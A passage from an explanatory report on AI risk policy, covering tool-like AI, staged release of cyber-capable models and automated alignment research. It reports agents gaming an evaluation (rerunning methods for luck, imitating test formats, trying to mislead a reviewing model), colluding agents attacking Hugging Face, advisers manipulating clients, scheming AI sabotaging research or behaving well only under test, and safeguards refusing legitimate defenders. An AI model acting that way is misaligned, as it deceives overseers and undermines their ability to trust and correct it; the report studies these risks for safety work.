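Drexler considered a related danger, that an adviser might manipulate its client. One plan might have a 90% chance of working if the client follows it, but a 50% chance of being accepted. Another might have a 60% chance of working and a 95% chance of being accepted. An adviser that aims for the best overall result would recommend the second plan, because its overall chance of success is 57%, compared with 45% for the first. The adviser could also improve its results by becoming more persuasive.

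An adviser that assumes the client will follow its advice would recommend the first plan and would gain nothing from persuasion. Drexler warned that competition might still favour appealing advice. His method also doesn't remove harmful steps from a plan, so people still need to understand the plan before they carry it out.

Several bounded systems might also act together as an agent. Drexler thought developers could prevent collusion by giving the systems different knowledge and roles. Some would compete to find faults in the others' proposals, with no memory of earlier rounds. The supposedly isolated agents that attacked Hugging Face worked under very different conditions. They came from one developer, faced the same test and had found a way to communicate. The attack doesn't refute Drexler, but it shows that developers can't assume that systems are separate. Drexler left open how to prevent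 agent-like behaviour from emerging in a large collection of services.

### What would make tools competitive

AI companies have mostly chosen to build agents. In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues described the leading companies as increasingly focused on general agents. In January 2026, Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* reported that Bengio believed most of them were still pursuing autonomous agents under pressure for quick profits and lower costs.

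Building agents became more attractive as models became able to complete longer tasks and Claude began to lead part of Anthropic's own research. Drexler's 2019 claim that general agents "offer no compelling value" therefore poorly predicted what companies would build.

Much of this work still resembles a service, in which a person assigns a programming task and the system completes it and stops. The growth in AI systems' permissions and working time is clearer than any growth in their freedom to choose goals. But a system pursuing an assigned goal can also behave dangerously, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

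Tools would be more attractive if companies had to pay for the harm their agents cause. Imagine that an agent saves a company $200,000 a year compared with a bounded service, but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident costing $50 million. The expected damage is $500,000 a year. If the company pays only a tenth of the damage and other people bear the rest, the agent is still $150,000 a year cheaper for the company. The bounded service becomes cheaper for the company once it has to pay more than 40% of the damage.

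Insurance could turn that risk into a regular expense. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering AI-related losses. If the law required companies to insure their agents, and insurers charged less for systems with narrow permissions, more companies would choose tools. But insurers have few past losses to base their prices on, and no insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so the most serious risks need direct regulation.

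Such a rule could require a person to choose the goal, approve any action that is hard to undo, and control what the system remembers between tasks. An independent checker could examine the other actions. If each check used as much computing power as the action, the agent's computing bill would double. The rule would hardly slow drug research, but it could remove much of the advantage of AI that writes software. AI companies would therefore have the most to lose from it in their own research.

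A better tool would also help. LawZero claims that its design, Scientist AI, has no trade-off between accuracy and safety, but people who buy agents want finished work as well as accurate answers. Its first customers may be companies that want to keep their agents and need a trustworthy way to check them. Such checks could make agents safer, but they could also make companies more willing to use them.

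A rule that favours tools has to cover the whole system a company operates, because a short program can turn an approved predictor into an agent. The limits have to apply to the permissions, memory and goals that the company adds.

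## Releasing dangerous capabilities to defenders first

Restricting what an AI system may do works badly when the same task can be helpful or harmful. A model that can find a security hole for a bank to fix can also find it for a thief to exploit. Developers can instead limit who can use the capability. Under staged access, they give a powerful capability to vetted users first and to everyone else only later, or never.

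In cybersecurity, it usually has four steps:

1. Before release, the developer finds that a new model can discover and exploit serious flaws in software.
2. It gives the model to vetted defenders, who search their own systems for flaws and repair them.
3. It gives the public a version that refuses dangerous requests.
4. It admits more users as repairs spread and its safeguards improve.

### Who gets which version

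Anthropic has run a scheme like this since April 2026 and reorganised it into three tiers on 6 October. *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd) and *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (Punto Informatico) describe the rules.

| Version | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Finding and repairing flaws in one's own code |
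| Defense Access | Infrastructure operators of any size, security firms, open-source maintainers, and researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Responding to attacks, analysing malware and confirming that flaws are real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised practice attacks, but no ransomware or damage to physical systems |
| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight controls | Almost everything |

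Anthropic tested the versions on multi-stage cyberattacks. Its safeguards stopped the public version at the first prompt every time and the Defense version in 46 of 50 trials. They never stopped the Red Team version, which completed 34 of 50 attacks, matching the success rate of the model with no safeguards. Someone who stole a Red Team account would therefore have the model's full ability to carry out such attacks. Protection for that version depends on choosing users carefully and monitoring what they do.

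Every organisation in the programme must let Anthropic keep its data so that Anthropic can look for misuse and trace it more easily. But this means that a hospital or power company hands over details of its own weaknesses. Anthropic planned to offer some customers an option without data retention.

Applicants for the Defense tier should hear back within days, while reviews for the Red Team tier take weeks. *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* says Anthropic expects to turn away some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users. The page has a section on appeals, but a slow appeal could leave a defender without the model for much of the time when it is most useful.

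A developer can also give defenders a model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and give the customer only a specific result, such as a suggested patch, so the customer cannot ask the model for an attack. This suits small organisations that need software fixes but not a research tool.

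### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

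One early discovery was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for strong security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The maintainers had fixed the flaw before Anthropic announced the project.

In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic later released Fable 5 to the public, a version of the model that blocks cyber work useful to both attackers and defenders.

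The partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found about 5,500 more by October. Punto Informatico reports that the partner data came from 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had appeared, equal to about 7% of the flaws. The true share may be higher because fewer than half of the partners disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

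The record for open-source software is more detailed. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

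Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the reported flaws, up from 6% (97 of 1,596) in an earlier count in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published in June. But the number of flaws waiting for a patch had tripled to almost 4,500. At the average patching pace since June, clearing that backlog would take more than three years, even if nobody reported another flaw.

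Critics think the project has achieved less than these totals suggest. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. It also found 1,654 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company lowered some of its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates.

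Many reports also turn out to be false, which wastes maintainers' time. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had examined 34 of them by early November. He found that 19 of those were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as minor ones. These figures come from one project, so they can't establish the error rate for all projects.

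Open-source projects often rely on volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Companies that repaired their own code fixed flaws much faster. Anthropic reported in its first update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker public model, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. The flaws in their code may have been easier to fix, but the comparison suggests that defenders now gain more from extra people to make repairs than from a better model for finding flaws.

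Attackers have made little use of the discoveries so far. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities whose discovery was attributable to Anthropic and knew of attacks using only two. The head start may have prevented attacks, or attackers may have had easier ways in. One security executive told Todd that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from, so a low number of attacks is poor evidence for either explanation.

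### How long the head start lasts

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. During this limited period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences against it.

Toner proposed the idea as an alternative to indefinitely keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching a fixed level of ability rapidly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

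The buffer matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can vet their users or take the models back. Defenders can estimate their margin by subtraction:

margin = months until an open-weight model matches the capability − months needed to find, fix and install repairs

Epoch AI puts the general lag of open-weight models at about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, puts it at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

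Suppose that defenders take one month to find a serious flaw. According to Anthropic, developers took two weeks on average to patch severe flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Users then have to install the patch, and the example uses three months as a rough figure for this. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take that long to patch, as Infosecurity magazine reported in October. The slow case also gives developers three months to write the patch, about the same as the 90 days the industry usually allows before publishing a flaw.

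| Time that defenders need | Open-weight model arrives after 4 months | Open-weight model arrives after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Fast repair: 1 month to find, half a month to fix, 3 months to install | Half a month too late | 2.5 months to spare |
| Slow repair: 1 month to find, 3 months to fix, 3 months to install | 3 months too late | Just in time |

Only one of the four cases leaves any time to spare. The example follows a single flaw from the day the capability appears, so each month a developer spends choosing partners reduces the spare time. The backlog in open-source software suggests that many repairs will take longer than even the slow case allows.

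Anthropic expected a longer lead over other AI companies. In June, it predicted that many of them would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they might release those models without safeguards against misuse.

Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open release of a particular capability, and forecasters can identify a coming capability earlier, so work on defences starts sooner. She supports limited delays, though she opposes permanent restrictions.

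### Building defences that don't depend on one patch

Defenders can also prepare for attacks that get through. Toner proposes training infrastructure operators, building new AI abilities into widely used security software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, two-factor authentication, and detailed logs. These measures protect a system even when it has unpatched flaws.

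*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) makes a broader case for this work. It argues that controlling which AI systems companies develop, and how those systems spread, gets harder as more developers can build them, and that such control also blocks beneficial uses. The paper therefore recommends that society reduce the harm AI does once it has spread, as well as trying to control its development and spread.

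Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects repair their software and resist whole classes of attack. The White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to check reported flaws and decide which repairs are most urgent, according to the security specialist Katie Moussouris. A clearinghouse can spare maintainers duplicate and false reports, but somebody still has to write and install the patches.

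### OpenAI's preparation for Astra

OpenAI began preparing defenders before it released GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, days after it slowed work on Astra because of the model's possible hacking abilities, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of an existing model with fewer restrictions on security work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

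OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced the new model together with two levels of access:

- Daybreak Blue is the starting point for most defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* explains that it covers finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to attacks and checking patches. Users get general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adapted to defensive work.
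- Daybreak Red provides models trained specially for security research, including GPT-5.6-Cyber. That model can find unknown flaws and combine several into a working attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

OpenAI loosened the restrictions partly because ordinary safeguards were hindering defenders. Axios reported that many of them had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. A security team often has to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a safeguard that checks only the request may not be able to tell the team from a criminal.

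OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months. The offer covers state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and non-profits, which might not otherwise be able to afford the models. Security companies can also build OpenAI's models into their products, so a small bank could benefit without running a model itself.

This approach follows Toner's advice to act on a forecast, and defenders start repairs before the most dangerous model reaches anyone outside the company. But if Astra finds kinds of flaw that the older model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, misses, defenders will need early access to Astra too. The size of the subsidy is also a poor measure of safety. Counting installed repairs would show whether the money had made systems safer or had mostly produced longer lists of flaws.

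### Why biology needs more time

A software company can copy a finished patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but even if an early model helps scientists design a vaccine, they still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients.

Toner sketches four kinds of preparation for biological attacks:

- screening orders for synthetic DNA, to stop people from buying the parts of a dangerous virus
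- developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses
- stockpiling protective equipment
- expanding systems that detect outbreaks

She says that she is not an expert in biosecurity and that these are examples, not a finished plan. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that could help beginners make known pathogens, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to that ability.

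Suppose a country needs three years to build stockpiles and outbreak monitoring. A seven-month buffer would cover less than a fifth of that. Developers therefore have good reason to restrict the most dangerous biological abilities for much longer than cyber abilities, and governments have to start preparing well before a model has those biological abilities. For open-weight models, filtering the training data offers some protection.

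### Leaks, exclusion and concentrated power

Theft of the model's weights would end the defenders' head start early, because the thief could run the model without vetting, logs or refusals. The findings need protection too, because a list of unpatched flaws is almost as useful to an attacker as the model that found them. Anthropic's public ledger replaces the details of recent findings with a coded fingerprint, which lets people check later that the company hasn't changed those details.

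Access can also leak without a break-in, through resellers like those that offer Claude in China or through an employee at an approved company who misuses its account. Products that supply only patches or alerts limit the damage because their users never control the model directly.

Anthropic estimated in June, when Project Glasswing had about 200 members, that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. The October tiers opened the programme to small organisations such as regional hospitals and town utilities, but those with no security staff may not be able to act on what the model finds. Even with cheaper access, a hospital still has to pay someone to test a patch and install it at night without interrupting patient care.

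Staged access also lets the developer choose who is protected first. The first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which could secure their products months before smaller competitors. CNA reports that Anthropic and the US government jointly vet members of the most permissive tier. That may improve the checks, but it would also let a government exclude foreign organisations for political reasons. After the export-control suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, defenders can't assume a tool they rely on will stay available.

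An independent body with published criteria could reduce this power. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, it suggested that a third party that brings together companies and public institutions might eventually be best placed to do such work.

### The case for early open release

Open release would solve the problem of exclusion, because any hospital, volunteer or foreign government could use the model without a company choosing among them. Independent researchers could also test the developer's claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic withholds details and expects people to trust it. He also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and if he is right, withholding Mythos achieves little.

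Opponents of strict controls add that restrictions are expensive and can threaten freedom. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even so, nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which gave inspectors an advantage that AI regulators lack.

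These are good arguments against permanent control but much weaker ones against a delay of several months. Immediate open release cuts the buffer to zero, and nobody can reverse it. Even in the fast case above, defenders would need four and a half months to install a fix, while attackers could use the same model from the first day. The small organisations that open release is meant to help would often be the last to install it.

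There is also some evidence against Schneier's claim about Mythos. Anthropic says the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. The simulations test more than the ability to find flaws, so Schneier could still be right about that skill.

The argument against open release weakens as other models catch up. Once an open-weight model can do the same work, restrictions on the original model mainly burden honest users, because attackers can download the open one. A developer could therefore announce in advance which test results from open-weight models would lead it to widen access.

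### When the model itself is unsafe

Staged access addresses misuse by people but does little about a model that is itself unsafe. A developer can vet the people who instruct a model, but this doesn't show whether the model will follow their instructions. Toner says her argument doesn't cover AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

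The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally, so no rule about customers could have prevented it. Releasing a model to defenders first might even make this kind of danger worse. Anthropic's Specialized tier gives the least restricted models to organisations that test power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. A misaligned model would then be close to the systems where it could do the most damage, even if its users were honest. Developers therefore need containment and monitoring in place before the first partner gets access.

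## Using the time gained for safety research

Containment, monitoring and alignment all need more research, and a delay gives researchers time to do it. How much a delay helps depends on whether the work has to happen in sequence or could be done faster by more people or more copies of an AI.

Suppose a team wants to test a model in 120 situations, and each test takes one researcher a week. Ten researchers would finish in 12 weeks, and 120 would finish in one week. Another team plans six experiments of two weeks each, but has to see each result before designing the next experiment. That also takes 12 weeks, and hiring more researchers doesn't help. A six-week delay gives this team time for three more experiments.

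### Why some research can't be shared out

*A note about differential technological development* (Nate Soares of MIRI, 2022) describes a toy model in which making human-level AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 split into five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, however many people join. There is just enough time if human-level AI is 26 years away, but if it arrives two years sooner, the long projects can't be finished, even if researchers have completed all the other work.

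Soares used the model to argue against safety research that also speeds up capability. The model also shows why a delay is valuable. If human-level AI is 24 years away, a thousand extra researchers can't finish the long projects in time, but a one-year delay would allow enough time to finish them.

Soares thinks observing how current models behave is easy to divide among many researchers. A large group could also study the inner workings of a single model together. He expects theoretical work to take longer because it depends on finding the right concepts. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers has to grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone can complete it. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes two of his examples, Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry.

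One reader objected that these examples all come from theory and mathematics, and that engineers share work more easily, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. Another reader replied that alignment isn't yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows what a solution would involve even in principle.

The model's figure of 25 years is invented. If the longest piece of sequential work actually takes decades, every delay that AI companies have proposed is far too short, but if it takes 18 months, Amodei's extra year or two could be decisive.

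AI may shorten some sequential work. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a company can use extra computing power to run more copies of its AI researchers and to let each one reason for longer. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that later models may develop better research taste, which would let them reach an answer in fewer steps. But neither change would shorten a test that requires observing a model at work for a month.

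*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also identifies work that can't wait for more capable AI. Agreements to share power, for example, may be possible only before an intelligence explosion, while nobody knows who will gain the most from it. Governments therefore need to spend part of any delay negotiating.

### Moving people and computing power

A developer can increase its safety work a lot with a fairly small cut to capability research. If a company with 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers moves 100 people from capability to safety, the safety team doubles while the capability team shrinks by 11%. The same is true of chips if safety starts with a small share of them.

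Doubling the number of safety researchers rarely doubles their results. Newcomers need training, and Soares has observed that talented alignment researchers tend to start their own lines of work instead of helping to finish existing ones. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so moving people to safety work without it may achieve little. Reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety, such as the 25% that Lifland and colleagues propose, would address this.

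A waiting period can also give safety researchers a better AI assistant than capability researchers have. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait, so this advantage lasts up to two weeks. With a 60–90 day wait, it could last for months.

Anthropic has moved staff in at least two rounds. Fortune (2026) reported that it had moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that dozens of capability staff had changed teams by the end of November, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running the company's models. At least 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, were following them.

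The later moves matter more for pacing because they take people away from building more capable models. But the totals combine alignment with security, monitoring and safeguards against misuse, so they don't show how many people now do alignment research. Protecting a model's weights from theft is necessary, but it doesn't make the model's goals safer.

Some of the new work suits the people who moved. Anthropic is improving the training data and the practice tasks it uses for reinforcement learning. Specialists who used to design these tasks to make models more capable can now look for tasks that accidentally reward cheating. Before adopting major new algorithms, the company is also checking whether they would make its models harder to monitor.

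Mowshowitz describes Amodei's outlook as an "operational excellence" theory of alignment, in which careful work and moderate caution make the risks acceptable. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they are enough for superintelligence. If he is right, moving engineers to safety work will make current models safer without solving the hardest part of the problem.

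### Anthropic's automated researchers

Drexler hoped that people could apply AI to the problem of managing AI. Researchers have begun to test this on small, well-defined problems. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an AI agent that made other models safer with little human help. The agent reduced the models' flattery, political bias and susceptibility to one kind of jailbreak (a request worded to get around a model's refusals).

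In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open research problem of training a strong model using supervision only from a weaker one. People would face a similar problem if they had to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The agents did better than human researchers.

In the broadest test, in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

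| Failure | Behaviour that counts against the model |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a harmful request in disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool result |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain a needless advantage |
| Deception | Stating, under pressure, something that it otherwise treats as false |
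| Hallucination | Making claims that the supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Writing differently about people because of their demographic group |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information improperly |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know |

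For each failure, the process had five steps:

1. Four AI "librarians" surveyed earlier research.
2. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results.
3. Another copy of Claude read the code. It rejected methods that used the test questions or copied a stronger model's answers.
4. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
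5. A separate program scored the result and added it to a shared leaderboard, and the agents tried again for up to 48 hours.

The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covered:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If training raised the share of cases in which a model was truthful from 40% to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues used three to five tests for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean. With two tests, for example, closing 20% of one gap and 80% of the other gives an overall score of 40%. A method that made no progress on one of the tests scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by doing well on a single test.

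The leading method for each failure also improved behaviour on a test the agents never saw. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations. When agents worked against only one test, their methods didn't carry over to new situations, so a variety of tests was essential. People had to check each test by hand before using it.

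The improvements may have made the models less useful. Chen and colleagues rejected a method if it clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, but their samples were so small that this check could miss a substantial drop of about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

The agents also cheated occasionally. A review after the runs flagged 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, the agent had run the same method again, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated the format of the tests or tried to mislead the model that reviewed their code. None of the flagged methods became the final method for any failure. But Claude also did the review after the runs, so the true rate of cheating may be higher.

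### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had each worked on AI safety for at least a year and written a paper on one of the failures. The participants had up to eight hours to develop a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On average, the agents overtook it after 6.4 hours. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, compared with 20% for the human researchers, according to Anthropic. In separate runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

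The contest favoured the agents. They could try a method, see its score and improve it, but the people could not revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. The people also may not have been the strongest in the field, since researchers at leading companies may have more time and resources.

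The difference in cost is easier to interpret. Running the model behind an automated researcher cost about $4 an hour in computing, while Chen and colleagues paid people $150 an hour. At $4 an hour each, running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the chips for training. Even if a human expert's first idea is better than an agent's, a company can afford to test far more ideas from agents.

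One experiment came closer to aligning a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated test of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

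This is a striking result for 60 hours' work by a weaker model. But Sonnet was trying to raise the score on the same test used to measure its success, so the figure may overstate how well the model would behave elsewhere. The early version had also already had some alignment training.

### Research without a score

Agents have done worse on open-ended research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) presented two case studies in which agents worked on research questions whose answers had not yet been published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results.

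The agents could also see from the score, every half-hour or so, whether they were improving. In open-ended research, an agent has to decide which experiment matters and what the result means, often without such feedback. If it works on a question that no person has studied, its reviewers will have little to compare the answer with. The August success is therefore weak evidence about alignment research as a whole.

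### What people can check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), examined which AI research people could trust. He wrote it before he joined Anthropic, a move he announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He divides research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of research | Example in alignment | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
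| Improving a number | Making a model cheat less often | Measure it again |
| Experimental science | Finding out when a model starts to deceive | Repeat the experiment and test its predictions |
| Conceptual work | Judging whether a plan for controlling superintelligence would work | Think and argue about it |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about experimental work, because people have a good record of judging it in physics and biology. He is more worried about conceptual work. Philosophers and political thinkers have argued over some questions for centuries without settling them, and alignment researchers already disagree about which of their colleagues' work is any good.

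He would therefore automate experimental research first. Thousands of AI researchers could then look for better ways to judge conceptual work. They might test whether people reach the right answer more often when they break a difficult question into smaller ones or watch two AIs argue opposite sides. They could also study a model's inner workings to see whether its reasoning matches its output.

These methods may not be enough. Carlsmith doubts that a crowd of amateurs could evaluate a new paper on string theory, even if they divided it into small pieces and listened to AIs debate it. But he is trying to reproduce the work of the best human researchers, which is easier to judge than the work of a superintelligence.

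### How errors and sabotage could pass

An AI researcher can mislead people without intending to. It may tell them what they want to hear, exploit a flaw in a test, or produce work that nobody knows how to judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives four reasons why such errors may be harder to catch than human ones:

- Training an AI to satisfy its reviewers leaves mainly the errors they are least likely to notice.
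- AI mistakes may not resemble the mistakes that reviewers know from human work.
- A solution may depend on arguments that people can't evaluate.
- AI researchers with the same parameters and training may all make the same mistake.

A hypothetical example illustrates the first reason. An AI makes 100 errors, and reviewers catch 90 and miss 10. The developer then trains the AI to avoid the kinds of errors that reviewers catch, and its next batch of work contains only 9 of those. The reviewers see 90% fewer errors and trust the AI more, but they still miss 10.

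The August study gives some evidence for the last reason. When the agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic technique, from an influential earlier paper. This did no harm because the tests showed that the technique worked. Without tests, the agents' agreement could have looked like independent confirmation.

People can also frame a question wrongly. A commenter on *Automated alignment is harder than you think* recalled aircraft that flew into the ground in the 1980s and 1990s while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. Engineers had checked whether the autopilots met the specification, but not whether pilots understood what the autopilots were doing. Researchers from outside engineering had to point out the omission.

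Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect. A scheming AI, one that hides its aims in order to gain power, could plant a subtle flaw in its research or withhold its best ideas. It could also behave well in the experiments people use to decide whether to trust it. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. Newer models recognise tests more often, so their good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that they aren't scheming.

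He sees three ways to proceed despite this danger. Developers could use AI systems without long-term goals, such as the tools that Drexler and Bengio propose. They could learn to detect and prevent scheming. As a temporary last resort, they could use an AI that might be scheming, but only for work that people can check thoroughly. They would also need to monitor that AI closely and restrict what it can access.

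### Using an unsafe AI to make AI safe

In response to the charge of circularity, Carlsmith argues that the AI researcher can be much weaker than the system people eventually want to build. It only has to match the best human experts, and making it safe should be no harder than making a superintelligence safe. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build this researcher and get its help.

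People can also benefit from an AI's work without trusting the AI. If an agent proposes a way to reduce sycophancy, engineers can use it to train a model, then measure the model's sycophancy on questions the agent has never seen. It doesn't matter why the agent proposed the method, as long as the tests are sound and the agent can't interfere with them.

That answer is convincing for failures people already know how to measure, but weaker when AI also supplies the tests. In the August study, another Claude model both conducted the simulated conversations and judged the behaviour in them. A blind spot shared by all Claude models could have affected both the methods and the judgement. Testers could reduce this risk by using models from a different developer and having people review a sample.

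The answer doesn't work for a failure that nobody has thought to test for, or when the main product is a judgement, such as a conclusion that a new model is safe enough to use. Experiments can support that judgement, but somebody still has to weigh the results, and if people leave that to the AI, they have to trust it after all.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge another limit: some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. The agents tested about 150 methods per failure because each took roughly half an hour to train. If every test took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days for the same number. Capability researchers often get feedback faster, so AI could speed up their work more. Automated safety research therefore still needs the time a delay provides, and Carlsmith warns that attempting it during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

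### The pessimists and the optimists

Pessimists think research on today's models misses the decisive problem. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that many failures of superintelligent AI don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous. For instance, testing a model that has no chance of taking power can't reveal what it would do if it had one. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail and correcting it, but the first serious failure of a superintelligence could leave them no chance to correct it.

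MIRI also argues that training mostly changes a model's outward behaviour. If developers penalise dangerous thoughts, they may just teach the model to hide them. On this view, the August methods could improve every score without changing the model's underlying goals. Carlsmith has met people who are even more pessimistic and believe that any AI capable of serious science would also scheme.

Carlsmith agrees that people will need much better concepts before they can build a safe superintelligence, but he thinks experiments can test many of them. General relativity, for example, was a great conceptual advance, and physicists could still check its predictions. Soares cites the same theory as work that nobody could have hurried. Both can be right, because an idea may take one person years to find and others much less time to check. In that case, AI is most useful for proposing ideas that people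 can test.

Optimists, too, expect to solve the problem in stages. A reader of Soares's essay described an approach in which people align each generation of AI well enough for it to help align the next. This works only if developers never build anything more powerful than they know how to align.

The disagreement is largely about whether a method that works on one generation of models will work on the next. The August methods still worked on larger models, which slightly favours the optimists. But those models were far less capable than the frontier, and all ten failures were already visible in the small ones. A better test would develop methods on one frontier model and apply them, unchanged, to its successor. If the methods lost much of their effect with each generation, the pessimists' case would be considerably stronger.

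Developers don't have to settle this before they use a delay. AI agents can start on the measurable failures immediately, since that work takes few resources and people can check it. Theoretical projects and long tests of the newest models should also begin on the first day, because adding researchers later can't make up for a late start.

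## Deciding when it is safe to continue

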